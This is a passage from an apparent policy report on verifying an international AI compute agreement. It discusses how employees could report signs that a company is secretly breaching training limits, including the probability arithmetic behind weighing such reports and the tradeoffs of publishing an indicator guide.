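| The customer gives a home address and no other location for the chips | Easy to use, because BIS limits it to orders too large for personal use |
| The data center cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling or space to run the chips | Easy to check, and expensive for a buyer to fake |
| The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022 | Easy to check, but true of every company founded since then |
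| The English version of the customer's website differs from other versions in ways "that raise red flags" | Hard to use, because the seller has to guess which differences matter |

The entry on power and cooling is a good model for an AI guide because it names a physical requirement that a real data center has to meet. A front company will struggle to answer questions about it that an honest customer can answer easily.

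BIS also says sellers should then ask the data center for a written statement that it has the infrastructure, and ideally visit the site or send an independent auditor. They should look more closely at data centers with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, which is enough for several thousand H100s. Sellers may not deliberately avoid learning the facts, which BIS calls self-blinding. A customer's refusal to answer can be a red flag.

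Under a US export license exception for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use, reporting requirements apply if a company has not resolved a red flag within 60 days, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). A guide for AI company staff could also set a limit on how long to wait for a manager's explanation. But 60 days would be too long, since 1,000 chips could complete a forbidden run in 29 days at the speed assumed earlier.

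In November 2026 the US government addressed a problem like the split training run. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to export advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the threshold applies to the total across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work over a network as if they were one facility. A cloud company that rented Chinese customers 200 H100s in each of five linked buildings would exceed the threshold, but a technician who counted the chips in only one building wouldn't know it. A useful indicator for technicians would therefore need to mention both the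 number of chips and the network link.

The rule also covers data centers that start serving such customers after the chips have arrived. The seller may have asked all the right questions and received honest answers, and only the data center's staff would see the change.

### How much one report should change the verifier's mind

Even a well-written indicator will produce many false alarms if breaches are rare. Suppose 2% of companies commit a breach in a given year. Staff report a certain sign in 60% of years when their company is in breach and in 10% of years when it is not.

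Out of 1,000 company-years, 20 would then include a breach and 980 would not. The verifier would receive a report in 12 of the 20 and in 98 of the 980, so 12 of the 110 reports, or about 11%, would come from a company in breach.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the sign. It is the probability of a report if there is a breach, divided by the probability if there is none, which here is 60% ÷ 10% = 6. To update an estimate, the verifier multiplies the odds of a breach by this number:

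Odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The odds start at 20 to 980 and become 120 to 980, which again gives about 11%. A sign with a likelihood ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged, so it would not help distinguish a breach from ordinary work, however suspicious it looked.

| Reported in breaches | Reported in compliant company-years | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a breach after one report |
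|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 1 | 2% |
| 60% | 10% | 6 | 11% |
| 100% | 10% | 10 | 17% |
| 60% | 1% | 60 | 55% |

Cutting false alarms from 10% to 1% helps far more than catching every breach would. The verifier can also measure false alarms by running tests at compliant companies, but nobody can measure how often staff would report real breaches until some have occurred.

The result also depends on the starting estimate. If 10% of companies committed a breach each year, the same report would raise the probability of a breach to 40%. If only 0.2% did, it would raise it to about 1%. Two governments that trusted a company to different degrees could therefore agree on how often a sign appears in breaches and in ordinary work, but still disagree on how likely a breach is after the same report.

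A verifier overseeing ten companies would receive about one false alarm a year from this indicator and one true report about every eight years. If two inspectors needed a week to check each report, the false alarms would take up about ten working days of inspectors' time a year, which is little for a good chance of catching a breach.

A longer guide produces more false alarms and more work for inspectors. Thirty indicators of the same quality would produce about 29 false alarms a year and require more than one full-time inspector, which an international agreement could still afford. But if all ten companies were in one country and the verifier responded to every report with a challenge inspection, false alarms alone would use up the draft's limit of 20 inspections a year. Each false alarm also forces an honest company to open its records and may expose the person who made the report. An extra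 indicator is therefore worth adding only if it covers a way of cheating that the others miss.

A sign can seem rare to each employee and still be common across a company. If 400 people might report it, a 10% chance of at least one false alarm a year means that each person mistakenly reports it about once in 3,800 years. If each person made that mistake once in 1,000 years, the verifier would receive at least one false alarm from that company in one year out of three. The verifier therefore has to test an indicator by counting reports from the whole company, not just by asking whether a typical employee found the sign unusual.

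Most false alarms need not reach an inspector, because the verifier can first look up one more fact. Suppose the fact is true in 90% of the reported cases that involve a breach and in 5% of those that do not. If the fact is true, the probability of a breach rises from 11% to 69%. If it is false, the probability falls to about 1%, lower than it was before the report. Each entry in a guide should therefore include such a follow-up fact.

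### Three worked indicators

These examples use the limits in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. The wording is invented, and a real verifier would need to test it.

| What the guide would ask staff to report | Who would see it | Innocent explanations | Follow-up fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My job started from a saved model that its approval does not name." | Engineer | A restart after a crash; an old code name in the approval; a job that only tests the model | Which approved job saved that model, and whether the company added the two jobs' computation together |
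| "Someone told me to change a finished job's recorded purpose from training to something else." | Scheduler administrator | A wrong label; new accounting categories | Whether the job saved a changed version of the model |
| "More than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, arrived together, and none of their serial numbers is on the register." | Data center technician | A recent delivery; replacements for faulty chips; a typing error | Whether the company gave notice of the move |

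### One model's training filed as several runs

The guide should only ask engineers to compare a checkpoint with an approval, which takes a few minutes if the company lets staff read the approval. It should not ask whether several filings are really one run, because engineers would have to know the counting rules and see all the filings to answer.

Crashes are probably the most common innocent reason for a job to load a saved model, and the easiest to rule out. A restarted job continues under the same approval, so the guide can list restarts as something engineers can ignore. A job may also load a saved model without training it further, for example to test it or use it as a teacher for another model.

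A dishonest company might say that the engineer loaded an older, approved model. The verifier could compare the files' digital fingerprints, but a company can change a fingerprint by slightly altering one parameter. The model's error at the start of the job is harder to disguise. A new model that guesses at random among 128,000 possible tokens has an error of about 11.8 (the natural logarithm of 128,000), while a well-trained model might have one of about 2. If the filing describes a new model and the engineer remembers an error near 2 in the first minute, the filing is almost certainly wrong.

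If the company claims the job started from an approved older model, inspectors can load that model and measure its error on the same text. The engineer's memory or notes would still be valuable, because the company could give the inspectors an edited log.

### A purpose that changes after the job has run

A company that trained a model above 10^22 FLOP without approval might later relabel the job as testing or as serving customers. Someone would have to change the record and might find the instruction strange.

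Honest companies correct records constantly, though. An engineer copies the settings from an old job and forgets to change the label. The finance department introduces new categories, and an AI agent relabels thousands of jobs overnight.

A first version of the indicator might read, "Someone told me to change a job's recorded purpose." If the verifier tested this wording at ten compliant companies and found that staff at eight had seen it happen in the past year, the likelihood ratio could be no higher than 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, even if the same thing happened in every breach. One report would raise a 2% probability of a breach to 2.5% at most, so the verifier should either drop the indicator or narrow it.

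The version in the table is narrower because it covers only finished jobs, and only changes away from training. If staff at just one of the ten companies had seen such a change, it would be a promising indicator. But with a sample of only ten, the true rate could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%. The verifier should keep counting false alarms after it issues the guide.

The follow-up fact helps distinguish training from a mislabeled test because only training changes a model. If an engineer had chosen the wrong label for a test, the job would not have saved a changed model. If it did save one, inspectors can ask to see the approval, which the company will be able to produce if it has only renamed its categories.

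### Chips that are not on the register

A technician who reported every unlisted serial number would overwhelm the verifier. A company that replaced 5% of its 100,000 chips each year would add about 14 new serial numbers a day. The draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities is a convenient cutoff, because most replacements for faulty chips would arrive in smaller batches.

Large deliveries can also be lawfully missing from the register, because the draft lets governments update it as rarely as every 90 days. If 64 H100s arrived on March 3 and the latest version was dated February 20, the chips might not appear until May 21. The verifier could wait for the next version, but a company with 1,000 unlisted chips could complete a forbidden run and remove them before then.

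The notice of the move is a better thing to check next. The draft requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, so chips that arrived lawfully on March 3 should appear in a notice dated February 17 or earlier. A clerk could look for it in minutes. If there is no notice, the verifier can trace the serial numbers through the chip maker's sales records, since the draft would also track newly made chips. The missing notice could be an honest mistake, but the company would still have broken the notice rule.

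If possible, the technician's report should therefore include a few serial numbers as well as the building, the date and the number of chips.

### Signs that go out of date

An indicator can stop working because the rules change. In January 2025, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* added a red flag for cloud companies that helped certain foreign customers train AI models in export category 4E091, a new category for the weights, or parameters, of some advanced models. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule then removed the category. BIS is still concerned about training models for Chinese companies, and its May 2025 guidance warns that this may require a license in some circumstances. Someone who finds that 4E091 no longer exists might wrongly conclude that such training raises no concern.

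The same changes confused exporters about an older rule. Since November 2023, companies have needed a license to sell advanced chips to businesses headquartered in China, wherever the buyer's office is. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations, and after BIS stopped enforcing most of the new rule, exporters asked whether the old requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did. A verifier could avoid some of this confusion by printing, next to each indicator, the rule behind it and the date someone last checked that rule.

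Indicators can also become outdated as chips improve. "More than 16 chips" would be reasonable wording in a data center full of H100s. But a standard server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips is equivalent to about 18 H100s, so a technician following that wording would not report two whole servers. The guide would need a separate number for each common chip model, and someone would have to add new models as they came out.

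The IAEA's experience suggests that updates are easy to neglect. Its experts drafted the Physical Model in the late 1990s and revised only selected volumes in the following decade, according to Reed and Feldman. AI changes much faster than uranium enrichment, so a verifier should probably retest its guide every year and delete entries as readily as it adds them.

### Whether checklists help people notice

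Auditors have used lists of red flags for decades, but experiments suggest that a list can make them worse at detecting fraud. In *The Efficacy of a Red Flags Questionnaire for Assessing the Possibility of Fraud*, Pincus (1989) asked auditors to assess a case with fraud and a case without it, some with a questionnaire and others without. Those with the questionnaire considered a wider and more uniform set of signs. Both groups did about equally well on the case without fraud, but the auditors without the questionnaire did better on the case with fraud.

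Asare and Wright (2004) found something similar in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools in a Fraud Setting*. They gave 69 auditors a case involving fraud. Those who used a standard checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than those who did not. Auditors who received a standard plan for testing the accounts also designed less effective tests than those who had to write their own plan.

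One likely explanation is that many signs on a long list will be absent from any particular case. An auditor who finds three red flags and leaves forty boxes empty may feel reassured, even if the three are serious. A checklist also doesn't show how to weigh one sign against another.

Weighting the indicators can help separate a breach from ordinary work. In *A Decision Aid for Assessing the Likelihood of Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, Bell and Carcello (2000) built a statistical model from a handful of risk factors, using 77 audits with fraud and 305 without. The model identified the fraud cases more accurately than practicing auditors did, and performed about as well as they did on the audits without fraud. An AI verifier could not build such a model in the early years of an agreement, because it would have no collection of past breaches to learn from.

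These experiments are only a rough guide to how AI company staff would behave. The auditors had to read a whole case and estimate the risk of fraud, while a technician only has to notice a fact and report it. Empty boxes on a checklist would do less harm if nobody asked the technician for an overall judgment. A verifier should therefore not ask employees to use a checklist to decide whether their company is in breach.

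As with role-specific training, staff may treat anything a guide leaves out as harmless. The verifier could ask staff to write down anything that struck them as odd before they read the guide, and could accept reports that match none of its indicators.

The verifier could test whether the guide makes staff overlook signs it doesn't list. It might give the guide to half of a group of volunteers, then describe to all of them a day at work that includes one serious sign the guide omits. If the volunteers with the guide reported that sign less often than the others, the guide would be doing harm, and the verifier would need to shorten it or rewrite its introduction.

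## Whether the verifier should publish its indicator guide

Once a verifier has tested its indicators, it has to decide who may read them. If it puts the guide on a public website, a technician who installs chips in an undeclared building can find it, and so can the manager who ordered the chips. The verifier could also publish some entries and withhold others.

### What publication would gain

The people who most need the guide are often the hardest to reach privately. A verifier is unlikely to have a list of every electrician, guard and chip supplier who works for a company, and a company planning a breach has no reason to provide one. The verifier doesn't need that list if the guide is public, because an electrician can read it at home without asking anyone at work. So can workers in a country that has not joined the agreement, like the Malaysian factory staff who made centrifuge parts.

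Staff could also check what their employer tells them against the guide. If a company's trainer claims that an undeclared building doesn't count, a technician could look up whether the guide contains that exception.

If the verifier published its guide, outsiders could correct mistakes in it, such as a wrong chip count for a new type of server. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues recommend building verification systems in the open as far as possible, perhaps with payments to people who find flaws. Baker and colleagues add that openness lets the parties test methods and trust them. This matters when the parties are rivals, because a government whose company is under suspicion will want to know that the indicator is fair.

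A verifier might resist publishing its indicator guide for bad reasons. The law professor Peter Swire argued in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001) that government agencies have strong incentives to keep too much secret about computer security because they face no competition. A verifier would be similarly tempted, since keeping the guide secret would shield poor indicators from criticism.

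A published entry also gives an employee something to cite. An engineer can ask a compliance officer, "My job matches this entry, so may I see the approval?" without accusing anyone. At an honest company, the question might uncover a clerical error before anyone reports the job. If the engineer does report it and the company retaliates, the entry helps show that the suspicion was reasonable.

Publishing the guide might also deter some breaches. Scher and colleagues expect the mere possibility of whistleblowing to deter them. Their commentary already names some breaches that staff could report, such as diverting new chips from monitoring or making them without required security features. A guide would make the threat of being reported more specific, because managers would know what every technician had been asked to look for.

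How much this would deter a determined company is unclear. Scher guesses that banning frontier AI research would cut the effort spent on it to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement. In at least two-thirds of the cases Beri and Baker collected, the organization had faced whistleblowing before, and in at least 53% it faced it again later. Most of these organizations had more than 10,000 employees, so repeated cases are not surprising, but earlier exposure had not stopped further wrongdoing.

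### What a violator would do with the guide

A company that reads the guide can remove the signs it lists. People do adapt to published rules. The bank customers described earlier kept each check within the reporting limit. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia designed several new chips for the Chinese market after the United States limited which ones it could sell there. But both were responding to legal limits, which an AI agreement would probably have to publish even if the verifier kept its guide secret.

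Software security provides closer evidence. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on software flaws after full disclosure with attacks after limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the possible targets. It also raised the risk of a first attack after someone had reported the flaw.

Publishing an indicator guide would probably help violators less than publishing a software flaw helps hackers. A disclosed flaw is useful to thousands of people who would never have found it. A company able to train a forbidden model has engineers and lawyers who can work out most of the signs from the agreement's text, just as the verifier did. The guide would still show them which signs the verifier had missed, which they could not easily work out on their own.

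The guide's innocent explanations might help a violator more than its signs. If an entry lets engineers ignore restarts after a crash, a dishonest manager knows what to say to an engineer who asks about a checkpoint. The verifier can't simply remove the explanations, because they prevent false alarms. But it can publish a test alongside each one, such as whether the restarted job has the same approval as the job that crashed. It can also keep secret which follow-up facts it will check itself, so a manager who can answer the engineer still can't prepare for the inspector's questions.

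A second objection is that a public guide would attract more mistaken reports. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how often they lead to punishment. If companies expect to be punished whether or not they comply, they have less reason to comply. A verifier can therefore tolerate many mistaken reports if it checks them before penalizing anyone, although checking takes time.

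Rivals could also use the guide to write convincing false reports. A company might want inspectors to disrupt a competitor, and a government might want the other side to waste one of its limited challenge inspections. Rewards for reporting would also give employees a motive to invent breaches. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for allegations that someone can independently confirm.

Withholding some details would make false reports easier to spot. Police often hold back facts about a crime so that they can recognize a false confession. A technician who saw chips arrive in building 3 could describe the loading door and the labels on the crates, which someone who had only copied an entry from the guide could not do. A disgruntled employee who knew the building could still make a convincing false report, so the verifier would still have to check the records.

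Finally, an employer might claim that the verifier had approved anything not listed in the guide. The verifier should therefore state in the guide, as in the role pages, that it is incomplete, and the agreement should rule out a missing entry as a defense. If the verifier also announced that it had unpublished indicators, the employer could no longer claim to know all of them.

### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

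Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, contrasts the computer security experts' slogan that there is "no security through obscurity" with the soldiers' slogan that "loose lips sink ships." In Swire's model, which slogan is right depends on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The combinations produce four cases, which *Cybersecurity Wiki's A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarizes. The last column applies them to AI.

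| Swire's name for the case | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Example for an AI verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Low | High | More than 16 H100s may only run together in a declared building |
| Military | High | Low | Which companies' records inspectors will compare next month |
| Information sharing | High | High | Someone changed a finished job's recorded purpose |
| Public domain | Low | Low | Large training runs need many chips |

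A verifier should publish the first example and keep the second secret. Whether it publishes the fourth hardly matters. The third is harder to decide because staff need to know about the sign, but a company that knows about it can avoid it.

According to Cybersecurity Wiki, Swire concludes that secrecy works best for organizations like armies, which can identify their own people and order them to improve their defenses. Disclosure works better when the defenders are numerous outsiders whom nobody can command, or contact without attackers listening in. AI company staff are much more like the outsiders, because a verifier cannot tell which of them are loyal to a dishonest manager and has no private way to reach them all.

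Swire also considers how much attackers learn from each attempt. A pit covered with leaves, for example, may catch the first trespasser but not the next, who has heard about it. The owner can restore the surprise by filling in the pit and digging another. A hidden camera can keep working because trespassers may walk past it without learning that it exists, and a high wall doesn't depend on surprise.

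Publishing the guide would weaken some indicators more than others. A company that knows technicians will report a thousand chips in an undeclared building still has to put the chips somewhere. But if it knows which job labels look suspicious, it can choose different ones. Inspectors can make other checks in their own office, such as comparing power bills with declared work, without telling staff what to look for.

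An AI company would have fewer chances to learn than a hacker. A hacker can test a firewall thousands of times with little effort or risk, whereas a forbidden training run may take weeks and could end in an inspection. A verifier's secrets might therefore last longer than those in software security. A company could still learn from how inspectors responded to its honest mistakes, and from former inspectors.

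"Swire on Disclosure" (*Shostack + Friends Blog*, 2004) objects that it is hard to estimate how much attackers learn, and that a defender who guesses too low will make bad decisions. In a comment on the post, Swire agreed that this was often hard to estimate but called surveillance the one clear case for secrecy. A cautious verifier would assume that companies will soon discover any secret sign that thousands of employees have read, and would rely on secrecy mainly for its own comparisons.

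### When publication would backfire

A simple calculation shows how much hiding it would take to cancel the benefit of publication. Suppose 50 insiders see a sign of a breach, and each has a 1% chance of recognizing and reporting it. If they act independently, the chance of at least one report is:

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

Now suppose the verifier publishes a guide that raises each person's chance to 4%, but the company reads it and hides the sign from half of them. The chance of at least one report becomes:

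1 − 0.96^25 ≈ 64%

Publication helps in this example even though the company hides the sign from half of the witnesses. It would backfire only if the company hid the sign from at least 38 of the 50, or about three quarters. As a rough rule, if publication makes each person four times as likely to report, it helps unless the verifier loses more than three quarters of its witnesses.

| Each person's chance of reporting after publication | Chance of a report if half no longer see the sign | Share who must no longer see it before publication backfires |
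|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40% | About half |
| 4% | 64% | About three quarters |
| 10% | 93% | About nine-tenths |

Nobody has measured these rates for AI staff. The verifier could estimate how the guide affects recognition by staging a breach at a volunteer company, as described earlier, and making the guide available at only some sites.

The company would also choose whom to hide the sign from, starting with the people it trusted least. If the 25 people who could still see it each had only a 2% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would be about 40%, and publishing the guide would have gained almost nothing.

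On the other hand, hiding a sign can create new witnesses. Suppose the company hides it from 38 of the 50 but needs help from five people, who then know there is something to hide. If each of the five has a 5% chance of reporting the concealment, and each of the 12 who can still see the sign has a 4% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 53%. That is higher than without publication, even though far fewer staff can see the sign. A company that could hide the sign by changing one setting would avoid this risk.

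The calculation assumes that one person's decision to report tells us nothing about anyone else's. In practice, colleagues share managers, loyalties and fears.

Suppose nobody at half of all companies would report anything, out of loyalty or fear, while staff at the rest are twice as likely to report as in the first example. The average person's chance of reporting is still 1% without publication and 4% with it. But the chance of at least one report is about 32% without publication and 44% with it, again assuming the company hides the sign from half the staff. If nine out of ten companies were silent, the chance would be about 10% either way. Shared fear therefore reduces the benefit of publication, although the company would still need to hide the sign from about three quarters of the staff before publication made a report less likely.

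The same assumption of independence can make several verification methods look stronger together than they are. Harack and colleagues give an example in which a cheat has a 20% chance of evading one method and a 5% chance of evading another. If the methods are independent, the chance of evading both is only 1%. Whistleblowing and staff interviews would not be independent, because employees too loyal to report a breach would probably also lie about it in an interview.

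If a manager gives 50 staff the same cover story, they may all dismiss a sign of a breach for the same reason. Publishing a way to test that story could make many of them doubt it at once.

Publishing the guide would also lead to more mistaken reports at honest companies. Suppose it raises the share of compliant companies with a mistaken report each year from 5% to 20%. If 2% of companies commit a breach each year, as in the earlier example, the probability that a company has committed a breach, given one report, falls from about 14% to 6%. A verifier overseeing ten companies would receive about two false alarms a year instead of one every two years.

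In return, the verifier would catch more breaches. Under these assumptions, staff would raise about 30 more false alarms for each additional breach they report. If each false alarm takes two inspectors a week to check, all 30 would take about 300 working days, a little more than one inspector's working year. Catching a forbidden training run would probably be worth that time.

### What other agencies publish

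Agencies that depend on outsiders to notice suspicious behavior usually publish the signs to look for, as BIS does for chip sellers. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, publishes red flags for banks and other businesses. So does FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes office.

These agencies still keep some things secret. US law forbids a bank from telling a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report about them. Customers can read the general warning signs but should not learn which one attracted attention. An AI verifier could likewise publish its indicators and keep reports confidential.

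The history of cash reporting also shows that hiding one sign can create another. Customers learned to split large transactions to avoid a report, and Congress made this a crime in 1986. Banks now look for a series of transactions just below the reporting limit. Similarly, a company that split a training run to stay below a threshold would leave a series of linked jobs.

The US Internal Revenue Service publishes the tax rules but not the formula that helps it decide which tax returns to audit. Taxpayers need the rules to fill in their returns, but they don't need the formula, and someone who knew it could adjust their numbers to avoid an audit.

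The IAEA also distinguishes between the information it needs from others and what it works out itself. The additional protocol publicly lists the equipment and materials that countries must report exporting. The agency's analysts use the far more detailed Physical Model to interpret what they see, and the agency protects the confidential information that countries give it. Even so, public papers such as Reed and Feldman's explain, with examples, how the Physical Model grades indicators, so outsiders can criticize the method without seeing how the agency applied it to a particular country.

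An AI verifier's problem differs somewhat from the one each of these agencies faces. A bank has a legal duty to report a suspicious customer and usually loses little by doing so. An AI company employee would be reporting their own employer, which may have read the same guide and may control who sees what at work. So an AI verifier has more reason than a bank regulator to consider how easily a company could remove or hide each sign.

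### Which signs to publish

The most useful distinction is between signs that are hard to remove and those that are easy to remove. Removing a sign may be hard because it takes money, causes delay or requires involving more people. Baker and colleagues point out that a country trying to hide a data center from satellites would face higher costs and need more accomplices, any of whom could reveal it. Publishing a sign that is hard to remove can therefore help the verifier even if a violator responds by trying to remove it.

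| Choice | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Signs that are costly to remove, such as large numbers of chips in an undeclared building | Companies can see what the guide leaves out |
| Distribution to staff only | Details of a particular site, such as its declared buildings | The company will probably see it, and contractors may not |
| Public principles with undisclosed details | Signs that are cheap to remove, such as job labels | Companies have to trust that the details are fair |
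| Full secrecy | Comparisons that inspectors can make without help from staff | Staff do not learn what to look for |

A guide given only to staff would not stay secret for long. If 30,000 employees received it and each had a one in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 95%. The company's managers would also receive it. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties agree on what a verifier may ask employees, so that staff could tell their company if the verifier pressed them for trade secrets. The company would then know many of the questions anyway.

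It still makes sense to limit who receives commercially sensitive information. A list of a company's data centers might help its competitors, and a technician at one site has no use for the list from another. The limit would be meant to protect an honest company's secrets, so a leak would not make the indicator useless.

Full secrecy would defeat the guide's main purpose, since staff can't look for signs they have never heard of. It might also fail if the United States or China were behind a breach of the draft agreement, because that country's officials might be able to read a secret list that the two countries shared. Harack and colleagues recommend that major states keep some of their own tests of AI models permanently secret. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to conduct independent verification alongside the joint effort. Any indicators that had to remain completely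 secret would probably belong in those national efforts.

For most of the guide, it seems best to publish the principles and withhold the details. Baker and colleagues tentatively favor publishing some details of verification methods and keeping others confidential, so that both the published and the confidential details can deter violations. Harack and colleagues want the infrastructure for testing AI models to be open but some of the test questions to be private, because a developer could "teach to the test" if the questions were public.

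The questions in a model test can be kept secret until the model takes it, but an indicator guide has to tell employees which signs to look for. The verifier should therefore disclose the signs but keep secret how it handles reports: which records it compares, how strongly it rates each sign and which combinations lead to an inspection.

For job labels, for example, the public guide might list any instruction to change the record of a finished job as something staff should report, but leave out which other records inspectors would then examine. A company could still choose a false label before the job began, which would take almost no effort and leave no change for staff to report. But it would not know which of its many other records had to agree with the label.

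If the verifier keeps some indicators secret, a company might suspect that inspectors had invented one to justify a search. Cryptographic escrow, which Harack and colleagues describe as a way for a party to commit to information without revealing it, could help. A verifier could publish a digital fingerprint of its secret list each January and release the list itself some years later. Anyone could then check the list against the fingerprint to confirm that inspectors had not added an entry after choosing their target. Harack and colleagues warn that escrowed information could be a lie if nobody ever reveals any of it, so the verifier would have to release old lists on schedule.

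The verifier could also publish accounts of breaches it had caught. *Shostack + Friends Blog (2013)* recommends that organizations reveal attacks on their computers, because attackers then have to replace the tools they used. It suggests keeping a random 20% to 50% of attacks secret and publishing the rest only after the cleanup, to avoid teaching attackers too much. Accounts of treaty breaches would give staff real examples and show them that reports lead to action. But these breaches would be much rarer than computer attacks, and a company might be able to identify the reporter if only three people could have seen the sign. The verifier would have to omit details that could identify the reporter or keep the case secret.

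To decide how much of an entry to publish, the verifier could ask a few experienced engineers to play the part of a company that had just read it. They would estimate how many people and how much money and time the company would need to remove the sign the entry describes. If one person could remove it in an afternoon, the verifier should publish only a general version. If removing it would take dozens of people or another company's help, the verifier should publish the full entry. When the engineers disagree, the verifier should start with the general version, because it can add details later but can't take them back once companies have read them.

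## Asking staff for facts and combining partial reports

Employees using an indicator guide have to notice that something is wrong. A verifier can remove much of that burden by asking staff for ordinary facts and checking them against the company's declarations. For example, a technician can say how many chips are in building 3 without knowing how many the company declared. The jury in the Bank of New England case combined employees' knowledge after the fact, but a verifier would want to combine it while the breach was still under way.

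### Showing employees the declaration in private

Baker and colleagues propose letting employees read what their company has declared about their own work. The company doesn't want the verifier to copy its training code, and the verifier doesn't want the company to see which line made an employee stop reading. A "low-tech" solution needs one computer and a carefully arranged room:

1. The company loads its claims onto a personal computer. These could include its training code and the amount of computing power it gave each project.
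2. The verifier takes a digital fingerprint of the files and checks it against the claims the company made elsewhere.
3. An employee sits down and reads the claims that relate to their own work.
4. One representative of the company and one of the verifier supervise, but neither can see the screen or the keyboard.
5. The verifier asks the employee in an interview whether the claims matched what they knew.

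The fingerprint prevents the company from giving the verifier a false declaration while showing its staff a true one. An engineer on the split training run could then see that the filed declaration left out the checkpoint their job had loaded.

Baker and colleagues propose that staff meet the verifier in person, in a building that the verifier guards, perhaps near the company's offices. They would meet there because encryption can't protect someone who is on camera or whose computer the company has tampered with. The company would have to send relevant staff regularly, so a visit wouldn't mark anyone as an informant. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so its length wouldn't reveal who had the most to say.

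Two half-hour visits a year for 400 people in key roles would take 400 hours. At a company with 100,000 employees, roughly the size of the chip maker TSMC or Amazon's cloud division, visits by everyone would take about 60 working years. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest sending mainly the most relevant employees and accept that this would miss some witnesses.

Somebody also has to decide which claims relate to an employee's work, and a dishonest company would choose claims that hide a breach. A technician might see only the page for building 2, which is accurate. With a search box, the technician could check whether the register lists building 3.

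Private viewing still relies on the employee to spot the contradiction and be willing to mention it. Baker and colleagues offer a less demanding alternative, in which the employee supplies information that should match the declaration and the verifier compares the two.

### Routine questions with checkable answers

| Employee | Question | What the verifier compares the answer with |
|---|---|---|
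| Training engineer | Which saved model did your last job start from? | The starting point named in the approval |
| Data engineer | How many tokens did the model train on? | The declared computation |
| Cluster administrator | How many chip-hours did each team use last month? | The declared chip-hours |
| Data center technician | Where have you installed chips since your last visit, and how many? | The chip register |

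Each question has a short answer that the employee probably already knows or can look up. The verifier should ask the questions before showing anyone the declaration, because an employee who has just read "800,000 chip-hours" may well recall that figure whether or not it is correct.

Factual questions also work when staff have been given a cover story. The Malaysian factory's staff might have reported nothing if asked whether they had seen anything suspicious, but they could have told an inspector how many casings they had made and who took the drawings away.

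Inspectors in other fields already have the right to question staff. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff at the facilities they visit, Scher notes. According to Scher and colleagues, IAEA inspectors may interview operators when looking for undeclared nuclear material. Their draft agreement would have American and Chinese officials interview researchers about restricted research, and the researcher's home government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. A verifier would need the same right to question engineers and technicians about chips and training runs, preferably without that overseer, because an engineer would find it hard to contradict a declaration in front of an official whose government had filed it.

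Questions are safer to answer when they are routine. If the verifier asks every cluster administrator the same five questions each quarter, an administrator who gives a damaging answer has only answered the same questions as their colleagues. Retaliation laws may not cover someone who doesn't suspect wrongdoing, so the agreement should require companies to let staff answer.

### Signed figures

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act is a precedent for the statements that Scher wants from at least five employees in different divisions. It requires chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify their company's financial reports, with criminal penalties for false statements. Scher considers the employee statements cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

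It would be more useful if each person signed a number. If four team leaders each sign for the chip-hours their own team used, nobody has to vouch for another team, and the verifier can add up the figures. A manager who wanted a false total would have to ask at least one leader to sign a false number, and that leader would then know the company was hiding something. The leaders should send their figures straight to the verifier, or the company could change them on the way.

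Criminal penalties could backfire here. A chief executive can pay accountants to check a quarterly report, but a team leader who fears prosecution over a typing error may refuse to sign, or may sign whatever number the compliance department suggests. The penalties should therefore apply only to deliberate false statements.

### Four ordinary figures that do not fit the declaration

Suppose a company declares 800,000 chip-hours for four teams' work in one month. The verifier asks each team separately, and they report 250,000, 310,000, 190,000 and 400,000. Each figure would seem normal to anyone who knew that team. The total is 1.15 million, which is 350,000 more than the company declared.

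If each chip has a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and runs at 40% utilization, as in the earlier examples, the missing hours amount to:

350,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 ≈ 5 × 10^23 FLOP

This is as much training as the company in the opening example did in its second building, and five times the draft agreement's limit for post-training.

The verifier first has to rule out innocent causes.

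| Innocent cause | What the verifier would ask for |
|---|---|
| Two teams counted the same job | Job numbers |
| A team counted hours that it reserved but did not use | The scheduler's record of actual use |
| The teams and the declaration covered different dates | The first and last day of each count |
| The company converted hours on older chips into H100-equivalents | The type of chip |
| The company listed some of the work elsewhere, for example as serving customers | The rest of the declaration |
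| Someone misremembered | A figure from a second member of the team |

Suppose two teams both counted a shared job of 120,000 chip-hours, and a third team counted 90,000 hours that it had reserved but never used. The fourth did 60,000 hours of work on older A100 chips, which are about a third as fast as H100s, and the company correctly declared this as 20,000 hours. These corrections would remove 250,000 hours from the gap. The remaining 100,000 hours would still amount to about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so the verifier couldn't close the case.

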